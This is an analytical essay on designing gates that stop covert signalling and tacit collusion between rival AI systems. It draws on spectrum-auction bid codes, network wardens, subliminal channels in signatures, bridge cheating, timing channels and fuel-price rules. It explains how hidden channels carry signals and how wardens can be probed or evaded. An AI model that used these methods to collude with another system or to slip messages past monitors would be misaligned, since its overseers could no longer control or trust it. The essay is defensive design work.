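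The threats worked about half the time with or without a code, so there is no sign here that the digits made them more effective. But there were few cases, and Cramton and Schwartz left out some uncoded threats that seemed to work at once, because those could have been coincidences. In one of the uncoded cases, NorthCoast and NextWave were fighting over Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000 and let NorthCoast have Canton. The "011" was not a code, since NorthCoast ended many of its bids that way as a kind of signature.

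### Hiding the bidders' names

Bidders can retaliate against a rival only if they know who it is. The FCC considered hiding bidders' names in its AWS-1 spectrum auction, but decided to publish them if the bidders were together eligible to bid for at least three times the spectrum on sale. It took a ratio that high as a sign of healthy competition. The ratio was 3.04, so it published the names. In the 700 MHz auction two years later, it hid the names until the end and showed only the standing high bid on each licence.

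Bajari and Yeo counted episodes of apparent retaliation in both auctions under four definitions:

| What counts as retaliation | AWS-1, names published | 700 MHz, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A company that has just been outbid bids on another licence that its rival wants and that it has not sought before | 317 | 275 |
| As above, and only one rival and one licence fit the pattern | 136 | 78 |
| As above, and the company keeps up the punishment while the rival keeps competing | 103 | 67 |
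| As above, and the company never bids on that licence in a later round when the rival does not | 38 | 17 |

The first row looks discouraging, since hiding the names reduced the count by only 13 per cent. But a company that can't see who outbid it will find it very hard to retaliate against the right rival. I'd guess that most of the 275 episodes in the 700 MHz auction were coincidences that happened to fit the pattern, and if so, many of the 317 in AWS-1 were as well. (Some bidders may have guessed who their rivals were, so a few of the 275 could be real.)

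The count fell by more than half under the strictest definition, which should filter out more of these coincidences. The 700 MHz auction also had more than twice as many bids, so episodes per bid fell by about 80 per cent. This is the best evidence in the FCC's record that a restriction reduced signalling through the choice of licence, but it comes from only two auctions, which also differed in the licences on sale and the number of permitted amounts.

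Bajari and Yeo also tested how companies chose licences. If a company bids only on the licences it wants at current prices, then whenever it switches from one set of licences to another, the new set should not have become more expensive relative to the old one. Bids meant as threats will often violate this condition. In the C block auction, some companies violated it in almost every round before round 93. In the 700 MHz auction, no company did in most rounds after round 33, and the other two auctions fell in between. This is consistent with the rule changes having made bidding more honest, but the same doubts about what else had changed apply here.

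Unlike the other measures, the number of times companies raised their own standing high bids increased, from 12 in AWS-1 to 265 in the 700 MHz auction. Bajari and Yeo do not explain the increase.

### An offer to split the market

Bidders can also use signals to make each other offers. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction in which each new bid on a block had to be at least 10 per cent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Its only credible rival, T-Mobil, opened lower.

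The odd figure of 18.18 makes sense because adding the required 10 per cent gives 19.998, or almost exactly 20. T-Mobil could take blocks 1 to 5 for 20 million and leave the other five to Mannesmann at the same price. It did so in the second round, and the auction ended. According to Klemperer, one of T-Mobil's managers said afterwards that there had been no agreement, but the company "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer". In an earlier draft of the same paper, Klemperer (2000) adds that, as far as he understood, this was entirely legal.

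A coarse menu would probably not have prevented this. If the German government had accepted only whole millions, Mannesmann could have opened with bids of 18 and 20 million. The lowest permitted raise on 18 would have been 19.8, which rounds up to 20, so the offer would have been just as clear. If the government had instead set a single opening price for every block, Mannesmann could have bid on blocks 6 to 10 and ignored the rest, which would have suggested the same split.

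Mannesmann also had to convey very little information to make this offer. With two bidders and ten similar blocks, five each is the obvious division, so it only had to indicate which five it wanted. The increment rule helped because it gave both companies the same calculation to make. This example does not show whether coarse price steps make collusion easier in general.

Klemperer recommends round numbers, fixed increments and anonymous bids for ascending auctions, but warns that these measures do not eliminate the risk of collusion. He thinks sealed bids are more robust because bidders each make one final offer simultaneously, with no earlier round to signal in and no later round to retaliate in. A series of sealed-bid auctions makes both possible again, although he still expects collusion to be harder than in a series of ascending auctions. A long dispute between two factions would be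 more like a series of auctions than a single one.

Bidders kept trying to signal with digits where they still could. Klemperer cites a newspaper report about Germany's next big spectrum auction, in 2000, in which one operator privately admitted changing the last digit of its bid. The change was a half-serious attempt to tell the other bidders that the operator would settle for fewer lots.

### What the FCC does now

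The FCC's recent rules rely more on hiding information than on restricting bids to coarse amounts. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) sets out the procedures for Auction 113, a sale of 200 licences with bidding scheduled to begin on 2 June 2026. In each round after the first, the software sets a price for each licence, initially 10 per cent above the last one, and the FCC can vary this step between 5 and 30 per cent. Bidders then enter a quantity of one or zero to show whether they want the licence at that price. A company that wants to stay in the running for a licence can name only one price, so the amount of its bid carries no information.

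Companies that drop a licence or add a new one have more freedom. Under the proposed rules in the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), they can name any price within the round's range, as long as prices above $100,000 are multiples of $1,000. For a licence priced at $10 million with a 10 per cent step, that leaves 1,001 possible prices, or about 10 bits, as much information as the three free digits carried in 1996. Rounding to the nearest thousand is coarse only for cheaper licences, such as one priced at $300,000.

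This is less worrying because other bidders rarely see the exit price. After each round the FCC publishes only the number of companies that want each licence, the current price and the next price. An exit price becomes public only if it sets the current price, which happens when enough bidders leave for demand to fall to one. The FCC doesn't reveal the companies' names or which licences each one applied for until the bidding closes. It also bans bidders from communicating their strategies in any other way, including through public statements.

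One commenter, Ravnitzky, asked the FCC to go further and delay releasing the demand figures, because bidders in small markets might use them to infer each other's strategies. Verizon objected that this would complicate the auction. The FCC rejected the idea, noting that Ravnitzky had offered no evidence that its existing procedures had helped anyone collude. It also said these procedures had been effective in past auctions, but the earlier notices it cites for this contain judgements about likely benefits, not measurements.

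The demand figures would be a much bigger problem in a contest between two AI systems. In an auction with dozens of bidders, a bidder who knows that three companies want a licence still doesn't know which three. With only two bidders, each can subtract its own bid from the total and learn exactly what the other did. Hiding names seems to have reduced retaliation more than anything else the FCC tried, but two rivals already know who they are bidding against. To get the same benefit, a gate would have to hide some of the moves, and the systems need to see most of those to compete.

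Marshall and Marx favour limiting what bidders can learn, but expect it to do little against large cartels whose members deal with each other repeatedly on many matters besides the auction. This is a further reason for caution, because two AI systems in a long dispute over territory, money and patrols would resemble such a cartel much more than strangers who meet at a single sale.

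## How do hardened protocols remove optional detail from messages?

The FCC's designers overlooked the last three digits of a bid because no honest bidder cared about them. Network engineers face the same problem on a larger scale, since every message between two computers contains many details that neither user cares about. Their main remedy is normalisation, which rewrites permitted traffic into one standard form so that optional details carry no information.

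A protocol is the set of rules that computers follow when they exchange messages. It divides each message into fields. The sender has no choice about some fields, such as the address, because a packet of data with the wrong address doesn't arrive, but has plenty of choice about others. Protocol designers reserve some bits for future use, and many receivers ignore them. Short messages often need padding to reach a minimum length, and the padding can be anything. An internet packet also has a 16-bit identification number, which the sender can usually pick as long as it differs from those of other recent packets. A 16-bit field that the receiver ignores can carry up to 16 bits of hidden information per packet without affecting delivery.

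### Wardens that rewrite traffic

Security researchers call a device that polices such fields a warden. The name comes from a puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape through messages that their jailer reads. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes passive wardens, which only monitor traffic, from active wardens, which also change it. An active warden typically sets unused, reserved and padding bits to zero, puts parts of the packet header into a standard order and evens out the timing.

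A warden that changes too much will break the messages people want to send. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) proposed a limit called minimal requisite fidelity, which is the least detail that legitimate users need. The warden removes any detail beyond that.

The limit is harder to find for photographs than for internet protocols. For a photograph, it depends on what people can see, so a warden can add faint noise but can't be certain that it has destroyed a hidden message. Fisk and colleagues concentrated on internet protocols, which have exact rules about what each field means. Noise would corrupt these messages, but the rules also show which values make no difference to the user. The researchers built an active warden for a network firewall and concluded that it could eliminate certain hidden channels completely, with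 high assurance. A project page from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) adds that such a warden acts on all traffic from the start, whereas most security systems respond only after they detect an attack.

Most moves in a contest, such as a price or a fishing zone, have exact meanings, so they are more like internet packets than photographs. If a gate added noise to a price, it would change the deal. The covering note that explains an offer is more like a photograph, because nobody can say how much of its wording matters. A gate should therefore restrict prices and zones to a fixed list and delete the note.

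Mazurczyk and colleagues point out that most wardens rarely change their rules, so two parties can probe a warden to learn which fields it leaves alone, then use those. Their warden keeps switching between random subsets of its rules. In their experiments, hidden transmissions took longer to finish, while processor load stayed close to an ordinary warden's. Switching makes sense on a busy network, where checking every packet against every rule would slow the traffic. A gate that handles one bid an hour can apply all its rules every time, so it has no reason to switch.

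### Normalising a move

A designer can apply the same method to a menu of moves in three steps: list every feature of a move that the rival could observe, decide which of them the contest needs, and fix or overwrite the rest. In the fishing dispute, suppose each system may now bid for a package of zones. The result might look like this:

| What the rival could observe | Does the contest need it? | What the gate does |
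|---|---|---|
| Which zones the bid covers | Yes | Accepts only zones on the list |
| The order in which the bid names them | No | Sorts them |
| The payment | Yes, roughly | Accepts only the nine permitted sums |
| How the bid writes the sum | No | Writes the sum itself |
| A covering note | No | Deletes it |
| The bid's reference number | Yes, but any number will do | Assigns the number |
| The time of the bid | Only the round | Releases every bid on the hour |
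| Drafts and refused bids | No | Reports them only to the sender |

Some details that look trivial, such as the order of a list, can carry a lot of information. If a package always contains five of the eight zones, there are 56 possible packages, and the choice among them carries 5.8 bits. But a system can name the five zones in 120 orders, which adds 6.9 bits. The gate sorts the names alphabetically, which removes more than half of the total capacity without removing anything either side needs to bargain.

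The gate can safely overwrite features that the contest doesn't need, such as a reference number, but it should not alter the ones it does need. If it silently rounded a bid of $4,260,000 up to $4.3 million, it would commit one side to paying $40,000 more than its system offered. It should refuse such a bid and let the system choose again.

The safest arrangement is for the system to send only the number of a menu option and for the gate to write the outgoing message from its own template, which leaves the system no field to fill in. A warden that instead cleans up a message the system has written needs a rule for every field that could carry a signal, and it will miss any field its designer forgot. Having the gate write the message is close to Lampson's remedy of letting the customer write the bill, except that the system still chooses what the message offers.

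The gate can also create new channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes one that arose from how operating systems numbered processes, or running programs. Many systems gave each new process the next number in a single sequence. A program could start two processes, see whether their numbers were consecutive, and so learn whether another program had started one in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Gligor's remedy was to assign unused numbers at random, which barely slowed the computer.

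A gate that numbered every submission in one sequence, including the refused ones, would have the same fault. If system A's bids were numbered 40 and 47, A would know that the gate had handled six other submissions in between. The gate could instead label each bid with its side and round, such as "A, round 12", which gives the rival no new information.

Shared space causes a similar problem. Gligor explains that when programs draw on one pool of memory, one can fill it and another can detect that its own requests fail. Dividing the memory in advance closes the channel, but can waste space that one program needs and another isn't using. A gate stores so few bids that it can easily keep a separate queue for each side.

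Designers can check much of this work by experiment. They can submit the same option to the gate many times, varying the wording, drafts and delays, and compare what the rival receives. Any difference is a channel for hidden signals.

Deciding what the contest needs is harder. Engineers can look up what a field in an internet packet is for, but a territorial dispute has no such specification. For example, a patrol boat can usually leave from either the eastern or the western harbour, but the choice matters when a storm closes one of them. If the gate always picks the harbour, it removes one bit of possible hidden signalling per patrol, but it will occasionally send a boat into the storm. Fisk and colleagues' high assurance applies to details that never matter, but many details in a contest matter sometimes.

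### How much leakage did official guidance allow?

Removing every covert channel from a shared computer can make it very slow, so the US Defense Department had to say how much leakage was tolerable. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its 1980s criteria for trusted computer systems, classifies a leak rate above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it.

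The same chapter considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because every system had some slow channels deep in its design and removing them could be very expensive. For anything faster than one bit in ten seconds, it recommends that the system be able to record use of the channel, so that administrators can catch serious leaks. Gligor doubts that such records can achieve much. Administrators often can't use them to distinguish hidden signalling from innocent activity, and generally can't learn from them what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first.

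Gligor also found little justification for applying the same limits everywhere. In one example, a computer holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image and would leak less than 0.2 per cent of the collection in an hour, a threat Gligor judged negligible. In a second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate tolerated in the first example.

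A designer should limit the total number of bits that rival AI systems can send over the whole contest, based on what the systems could do with them. The official guidance uses bits per second, but it was meant for computers that might leak large files, and two systems that want to collude may need to send very little. By the official figures, the systems would hardly need a menu. One unrestricted offer per hour carries 34.7 bits, or about 0.01 bits per second, which is a tenth of the rate at which the guidance starts to recommend auditing. The 72-option menu lowers the rate to about 0.0017 bits per second, which also satisfies Gligor's limit for encryption keys.

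### When one message has several correct forms

Flattening unused fields doesn't help if a field that users need has several correct values. Simmons found this problem in digital signatures. A signature is a number attached to a message. Anyone can check it, but in principle only the holder of a secret key can produce it. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to schemes for verifying arms-control treaties, in which one country places instruments on another's territory. The country that owns the instruments needs proof that the host hasn't altered their reports, and the host needs to know that the reports contain only the agreed data.

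In the scheme that Simmons examined, the host gets a key to decode each report before passing it on. If two different coded reports decode to the same text, the host finds only the data it expected. But an accomplice who can tell the two coded forms apart learns one bit from which one the sender chose. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host can't detect it even though it is in full view.

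In Simmons's first version, each hidden bit weakened the proof of authenticity by one bit. Digital signatures removed this trade-off. In both signature schemes he studied, a signed message was about three times as long as the text. One third carried the text, one third provided the authentication, and the sender could fill the otherwise unused third with a hidden message as long as the open one.

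*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a Carter administration proposal to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all in a surprise attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether a missile was there, and sign that single bit. Moscow could then count the missiles without learning where they were. But ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand, so a signature with ten spare bits could have revealed the location of every missile.

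Some details of this story are uncertain. Klaus Schmeh writes in a ScienceBlogs post (2018) that Simmons published his account about 20 years after the discovery, and that one reader doubted whether it named the right missile and treaty terms. According to Simmons, the United States dropped the plan because of its cost, not the flaw. The National Security Agency reportedly thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. None of this affects the mathematics, which Simmons published in full for the signature schemes.

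Anderson's remedy is a deterministic signature scheme, in which a given message and key can produce only one signature. The schemes at risk use a fresh random number for each signature, which gives the sender a choice that nobody else can check. A gate between rival AI systems faces the same risk if both sides want signed offers as a record. A signature can be hundreds of bits long, so a system that writes its own could send far more than the 6.2 bits in the offer. The gate should sign the offers, or each system should use a scheme that allows only one valid signature per offer.

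### What a collusion-free protocol guarantees

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, applied the same principle to whole games. They wanted players to run a game such as poker over a network without a trusted dealer and without giving cheats a new way to signal. Ordinary cryptography makes this difficult because secure protocols need random numbers, and players can hide messages wherever they can choose numbers that look random. Honest players cannot detect these messages, so Lepinski and colleagues concluded that the protocol had to prevent them.

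The protocol has two phases. All the random choices happen in the first phase, before anyone has seen a card. Players can hide messages in this phase, but they know nothing yet about the game, so they gain no more than they would from talking beforehand. The game is played in the second phase, with no further random choices. Each move then has exactly one correct message, given the player's earlier inputs. The player attaches a proof that the message is correct, and the proof also has only one valid form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

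Lepinski and colleagues defined the guarantee by imagining an ideal version of the game. Each player sits in a signal-proof cage, tells a trusted referee its move, and hears back only what the rules entitle it to know. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can achieve nothing with it that they couldn't achieve from inside the cages. They can still agree on a strategy before the game and compare notes afterwards. During the game, the protocol adds no signalling beyond what the moves allow, but it can't remove the signalling they do allow.

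A small game from the same paper shows the difference. A dealer secretly shows player 1 the colours of three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 then publicly guesses the colour of the first card, player 2 the second, and player 3 the third. If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card from the guess and will be right half the time. With a leaky protocol, player 1 could also pass on the second card's colour, and both would always be right. A collusion-free protocol prevents this. But player 1 can still give the second card's colour as its guess for the first. Player 2 is then always right, while player 1 is right only half the time. No protocol can stop this, because the guess is legal.

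Lepinski and colleagues proved that their guarantee also requires a finite game, moves that every player can see, and some private physical channel, for which they used sealed envelopes in the first phase. Poker meets the visibility condition because everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. If the others saw only how many cards the player exchanged, no collusion-free protocol of this kind would exist. A designer who hides moves to prevent retaliation, as the FCC hid bidders' names, therefore can't rely on this result. The result also doesn't cover physical signals, such as winks, coughs and the exact timing of messages.

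The guarantee covers any group of cheats as long as at least one player is honest, because an honest player has to check the messages and stop the game. If the only two players are AI systems that collude, the gate or the human users would have to take part as the honest player. A trusted gate makes most of the cryptography unnecessary, since it can act as the referee from the ideal game, receiving each option number and passing on only what the rules allow. The cryptography is more attractive if the two sides can't agree on a gate they both trust.

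A coarse menu therefore limits the moves a system can make, while a collusion-free protocol limits how the messages carrying those moves can vary. If the rules of the fishing dispute let a system bid any whole-dollar sum, a collusion-free protocol would preserve all 19.9 bits in the payment, because the sum is part of the game. The menu cuts this to 3.2 bits by changing the rules. However, a menu offers little protection if the messages that carry the moves can vary in other ways.

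### The board on the bridge table

Hidden signalling has been a problem in contract bridge for decades. Two pairs compete, and partners may inform each other about their cards only through their calls in the bidding and the cards they play. Bridge already has a coarse menu of 38 possible calls, so each call can carry at most 5.2 bits. Lepinski and colleagues say their protocol can cover bridge, among other games.

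Bridge players used to speak their calls, so they could vary their tone of voice. Tournament organisers normalised the calls by replacing speech with bidding boxes, which hold a printed card for each call. In major events they also put a screen across the table so that partners can't see each other, and the calls pass under it on a tray.

In 2015, players who had studied videos of matches accused several of the world's leading pairs of signalling through other details. The European Bridge League concluded that one pair had passed information by where they placed the board (the holder that carries the cards). It banned another pair over the angle at which they laid down their cards, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned that ban in 2018 because it found the case unproven.

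The 2017 edition of the laws of bridge requires the board to stay in the centre of the table, correctly oriented, until play ends, so players cannot choose its position. A partner could reliably tell apart only a few positions of a board or a card, so each would carry perhaps one or two bits, less than a single call. But a player can signal with the board without making a worse bid, and opponents, who are entitled to know what a pair's calls mean, would not have thought to ask about its position.

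A designer who started from the list of legal moves would have missed this channel, because placing the board is not a move. The designer has to start from everything the other side can observe. For AI systems behind a gate, that could include the size of a file, a dropped connection or a request for more time. The accusers in 2015 could test their suspicions because they had video of the table and a record of every hand. A gate should likewise keep each system's original submissions and a record of the information the system had when it made them, so that investigators can later check a detail that nobody had thought to standardize.

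## What does fixing the time of each move achieve?

A bridge player can place the board in only a few distinguishable positions, but an AI system can submit an offer at thousands of different moments. It can send up to 11.8 bits by choosing a particular second within an hour, and up to 16.4 bits by choosing one within a day.

A gate can reduce this by adding a random delay to each move, so that the rival sees only roughly when the system acted, or by holding all moves and releasing them together at set times.

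### One bit per window

When the gate releases moves together, the rival can see only whether a system moved in that window or passed. That is at most one bit. The table compares this with a rule that allows one move per window at any second the system likes:

| Length of window | Timing bits per day, any second | Timing bits per day, released together | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 8,540 | 1,440 | 30 seconds |
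| Hour | 284 | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Day | 16.4 | 1 | 12 hours |

These are upper limits for timing alone. The option to pass adds much less than one bit if the system also chooses what to offer.

No timing code can beat one bit per window. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, describe a simple channel in which each response comes after either one tick of a clock or two. A sequence that lasts $k$ ticks must end with one of these two responses, so the number of possible sequences is

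$$N(k) = N(k-1) + N(k-2)$$

The number of sequences follows the Fibonacci rule and grows by a factor of about 1.618 per tick, so the capacity is $\log_2 1.618$, or 0.69 bits per tick. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) show in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that also allowing longer waits raises the capacity towards one bit per tick, but not past it.

A designer could reduce the timing bits further by adding noise to the schedule, but both sides would lose moves. If the gate discarded half of all moves at random, a pass would always look like a pass, but a move would get through only half the time. The formula Moskowitz and colleagues give for such a channel yields 0.32 bits per window. Making the windows three times as long would reduce the timing bits per day by about as much, without discarding any moves.

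### Is a random delay any better?

Suppose a system makes one offer at some point in an hour. The gate can either release offers every ten minutes or delay each one by a random amount of up to ten minutes, with every delay equally likely. The average wait is five minutes either way, but set releases limit hidden signalling slightly more. With set releases, the rival sees one of six times, which carries at most 2.6 bits. With random delays, the offer can arrive anywhere in a span of 70 minutes, and each arrival leaves ten minutes of doubt about when the system sent it, so the capacity is $\log_2(70/10)$, or 2.8 bits.

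Kang and Moskowitz warn against delays with a maximum, because a sender can always wait longer than the maximum and be sure that the receiver notices. Delays with no upper limit avoid this problem. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012) analysed one signalling scheme under both kinds of delay in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing*. The scheme could send an unlimited number of bits over time when the delay had a maximum, but only a finite number when it had none.

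The drawback of random delays with no upper limit is that some moves arrive very late. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the usual choice, and average five minutes, about one offer in 400 would wait more than half an hour. A side can plan around a release every hour more easily than around a small chance of a long delay. Releasing moves at set times also stops the order of the two moves from carrying information, and prevents either system from reacting to the other's move within a window.

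### Fuzzy time

Computer engineers tried random timing in the VAX security kernel, a Digital Equipment Corporation program designed to let several virtual computers share one machine without leaking secrets between them. The machine's processors reached memory through a shared bus, and a program on one processor could slow another's access by flooding the bus with requests. A receiver with an accurate clock could detect the slowdowns, so two programs could signal this way at more than 1,000 bits per second.

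Hu, who worked at Digital, responded with fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock available to a program. The kernel delayed any event that could serve as a clock, such as the arrival of data from a disk, until the next tick of a clock that ticked at random intervals. The ticks averaged 20 milliseconds apart, so a receiver got about 50 signals per second instead of 1,000. Each processor had its own fuzzy clock, which made it hard for the sender to know when the receiver was taking a reading.

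Digital's engineers built a test program to exploit the remaining channel and reported a rate below ten bits per second. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, pointed out that this was only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, because a better program might achieve a higher rate. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the capacity, because even a tenth of a second allowed $2^{100}$ input sequences, far too many to optimise over. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, later predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or one bit per average tick.

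Gray proposed an alternative that is closer to a gate with set release times. At each tick of a fixed ten-millisecond clock, the system randomly chooses how the processors share the bus until the next tick. Either they compete for it as usual, or each gets a fixed time slice that no other processor can use. While time slices are in use, one program can't affect another's speed, so the capacity is zero.

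Gray calculated that this channel carries just under 700 bits per second if the processors always compete for the bus, and that the rate falls almost in a straight line to zero as time slices become more common. The maximum is well above the rates reported for fuzzy time, but a designer can choose any point on the line and know how much bus capacity it will leave idle. Capacity is lost because a processor must wait for its slice even when no other processor is using the bus.

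Fuzzy time used only 5 to 6 per cent of processor time, but Gray noted that nobody had reported how much it slowed responses, and considered it unsuitable for systems that must react in real time. It also needed so many random numbers that the designers settled for a lower-quality generator, and an attacker who could predict the clock ticks would undo much of the protection. A gate with a public timetable avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on keeping its timing secret.

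### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz worked on a related problem at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A computer with low security clearance sends messages to one with high clearance, and no information should flow back. The sender needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to send it again. But if the receiver controls when the acknowledgements go out, it can signal through their timing.

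Their device, the Pump, sits between the two computers. It stores each message in a buffer and acknowledges it to the sender itself, while the receiver collects messages at its own pace. If the Pump kept acknowledging messages faster than the receiver collected them, the buffer would fill up, and the sender would then have to wait for the receiver to make room. So the Pump spaces its acknowledgements to match the receiver's average speed over many recent messages, and adds a random delay to each acknowledgement.

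Because of the averaging, a receiver that slows down to send a signal also slows down its later signals. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the worst-case capacity is inversely proportional to the size of the buffer. If an unprotected link could leak 1,000 bits per second, a buffer of 100 messages would cut this to 10 bits per second. They considered the bound conservative but did not fully analyse every strategy. When neither computer is trying to signal, the Pump barely slows the link.

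Fixing the time of each move allows a simpler gate between rival AI systems. The gate stores only one move per side per window, so it won't run out of room and can confirm each move as soon as it arrives, whatever the rival is doing. The sender therefore learns nothing about the rival's timing from the confirmation.

### Trading in batches

Fixed times could help honest participants in financial exchanges. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders and run a sealed auction at short fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, instead of processing each order as it arrives. These frequent batch auctions treat all orders within an interval as simultaneous, so traders compete on price instead of speed. The proposal was meant to end a race in which trading firms spend heavily to be a fraction of a millisecond faster than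 each other. Investors have to wait for the interval to end, but a delay of a tenth of a second matters very little to most of them.

Intervals this short would hardly restrict signalling. A trader that can act or pass ten times a second can send up to ten bits per second, far more than two colluding systems would need. To limit signalling, a designer needs intervals thousands of times longer, which makes the drawbacks of delay a serious concern.

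### Perth's petrol stations

Since January 2001, Western Australia has run something close to a gate with a daily window. Under its FuelWatch programme, every petrol station must send the state government its next day's prices by 2 p.m. and then charge those prices for 24 hours from 6 a.m. the next day. The government publishes each station's prices online, including the next day's from 2.30 p.m.

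In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 1.6 million of these prices from stations in and around Perth. Petrol prices there move in cycles, with a jump of about 11 cents a litre followed by small daily cuts. Until April 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week, and the average cycle lasted from 7 to 35 days. Then nearly all the jumps moved to Thursdays, and the cycle settled at one week. From March 2010, the daily cuts also converged on 2 cents.

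Perth's average retail margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, so the rule of Thursday jumps and 2-cent cuts can't explain all of the increase. Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents more than margins in other Australian cities, depending on the years and assumptions used.

Byrne and de Roos found no sign that the companies needed to talk. BP, the largest retailer with 22 per cent of stations, led the change by moving its prices first and testing whether rivals would follow. The transition took until August 2012 and included a price war between BP and Caltex.

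Under FuelWatch, stations set their prices simultaneously, once a day, with nearly perfect compliance, which is what a designer would want from fixed timing. Rivals still learned to coordinate through the prices they set. Over the roughly 1,200 days of the transition, a station that only chose each day whether to raise its price could have sent about 1,200 bits, and the size of each change could carry more. A daily window that tightly limits signalling in a week-long contest therefore leaves room for much more in a contest that lasts years.

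The programme may even have helped retailers coordinate. It gave every company a complete record of its rivals' prices, while Byrne and de Roos estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of shoppers checked the website on a given day. It also gave the companies the same calendar, which made Thursday easy to agree on. But the rule had been in force for eight years before the Thursday jumps began, so it clearly wasn't enough to cause them. Retailers in Melbourne also coordinated without FuelWatch. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, they used a private platform to share price data, and their margins rose by about 30 per cent over seven years.

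### Germany's noon rule

Germany introduced a looser rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. Petrol stations may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. Before the rule, prices changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Afterwards they changed six or seven times a day, according to the government's first assessment, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*.

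The rule is a weak limit on signalling because it fixes the time of only one kind of move. A station can send about 46 bits a day by choosing the minute of each of five price cuts, compared with one bit by choosing whether to raise its price at noon.

The rule also seems to have made petrol more expensive. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after it took effect. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while the change for diesel was not statistically significant. Every station came under the rule on the same day, so the study had no control group, and the period included Easter. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and found an increase of nearly 5 cents for petrol and no discernible effect on diesel.

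The increase has at least two possible explanations. Predictable prices may make tacit coordination easier, a possibility Jung and colleagues mention. Or stations may charge extra at noon because they can't raise prices again for 24 hours if their costs go up. Heise's *ADAC: Austria model makes refueling more expensive* reports that the motoring club ADAC favours the second explanation. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices reached a record 14.6 cents for one common grade of petrol, as one would expect if stations set high prices at noon and then cut them.

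The second explanation seems more likely for the first weeks. Margins jumped at once and peaked within a week, whereas Perth's retailers took more than three years to coordinate. The increase was also about 0.8 cents smaller at the big chains than at small and independent stations, which doesn't look like a change led by dominant companies. If this is right, the German figures mostly measure the effect of having to wait, in a market where costs were changing unusually fast.

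Germany also shows what happens without a gate. Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* reports an analysis of official price data that found 2,995 of 15,240 stations had apparently raised prices outside the permitted time by 11 May. They did so around 17,000 times, or on nearly 3 per cent of all station-days. A gate that holds every move closes the timing channel, which stays open if participants can break the rule and answer for it later.

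Austria has had a noon rule since 2011, but Jung and colleagues describe the evidence on how it affects average prices as inconclusive. Austria also differs in publishing only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, which gives stations a reason to compete for a place on the list. It tightened its rule during the 2026 crisis. Statement's *Austria Lifts Temporary Restrictions on Fuel Prices* (2026) reports that from 16 March to 12 April, stations could raise prices only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. By September, German politicians were reconsidering their own version. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, was due to debate it on the initiative of Schleswig-Holstein, according to dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026).

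### When can a side afford to wait?

How much harm a window does depends on how quickly the situation changes compared with the window's length. Two states negotiating over a fishing ground for six months would lose very little from hourly releases, and probably not much from daily ones, which would still leave ample time for a hundred rounds. Procurement is easier still, because buyers often set a deadline and open all the bids together anyway.

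At the other extreme, an intruder in a computer network can do serious damage in minutes, so a defender that may act only on the hour would often be too late. Even acting once a minute may be too slow, and it would let the defender signal up to 1,440 bits a day through its choice of when to act.

Much of this problem disappears if the same gate controls both sides' moves. If rival A can launch its boats only on the hour, B doesn't have to guard against a launch at twenty past. B still has to react to anything the gate doesn't control, such as a storm, a third country's ships or forces that A's commanders direct themselves. A boat that left on the hour can also arrive at any time, although B will have had some warning.

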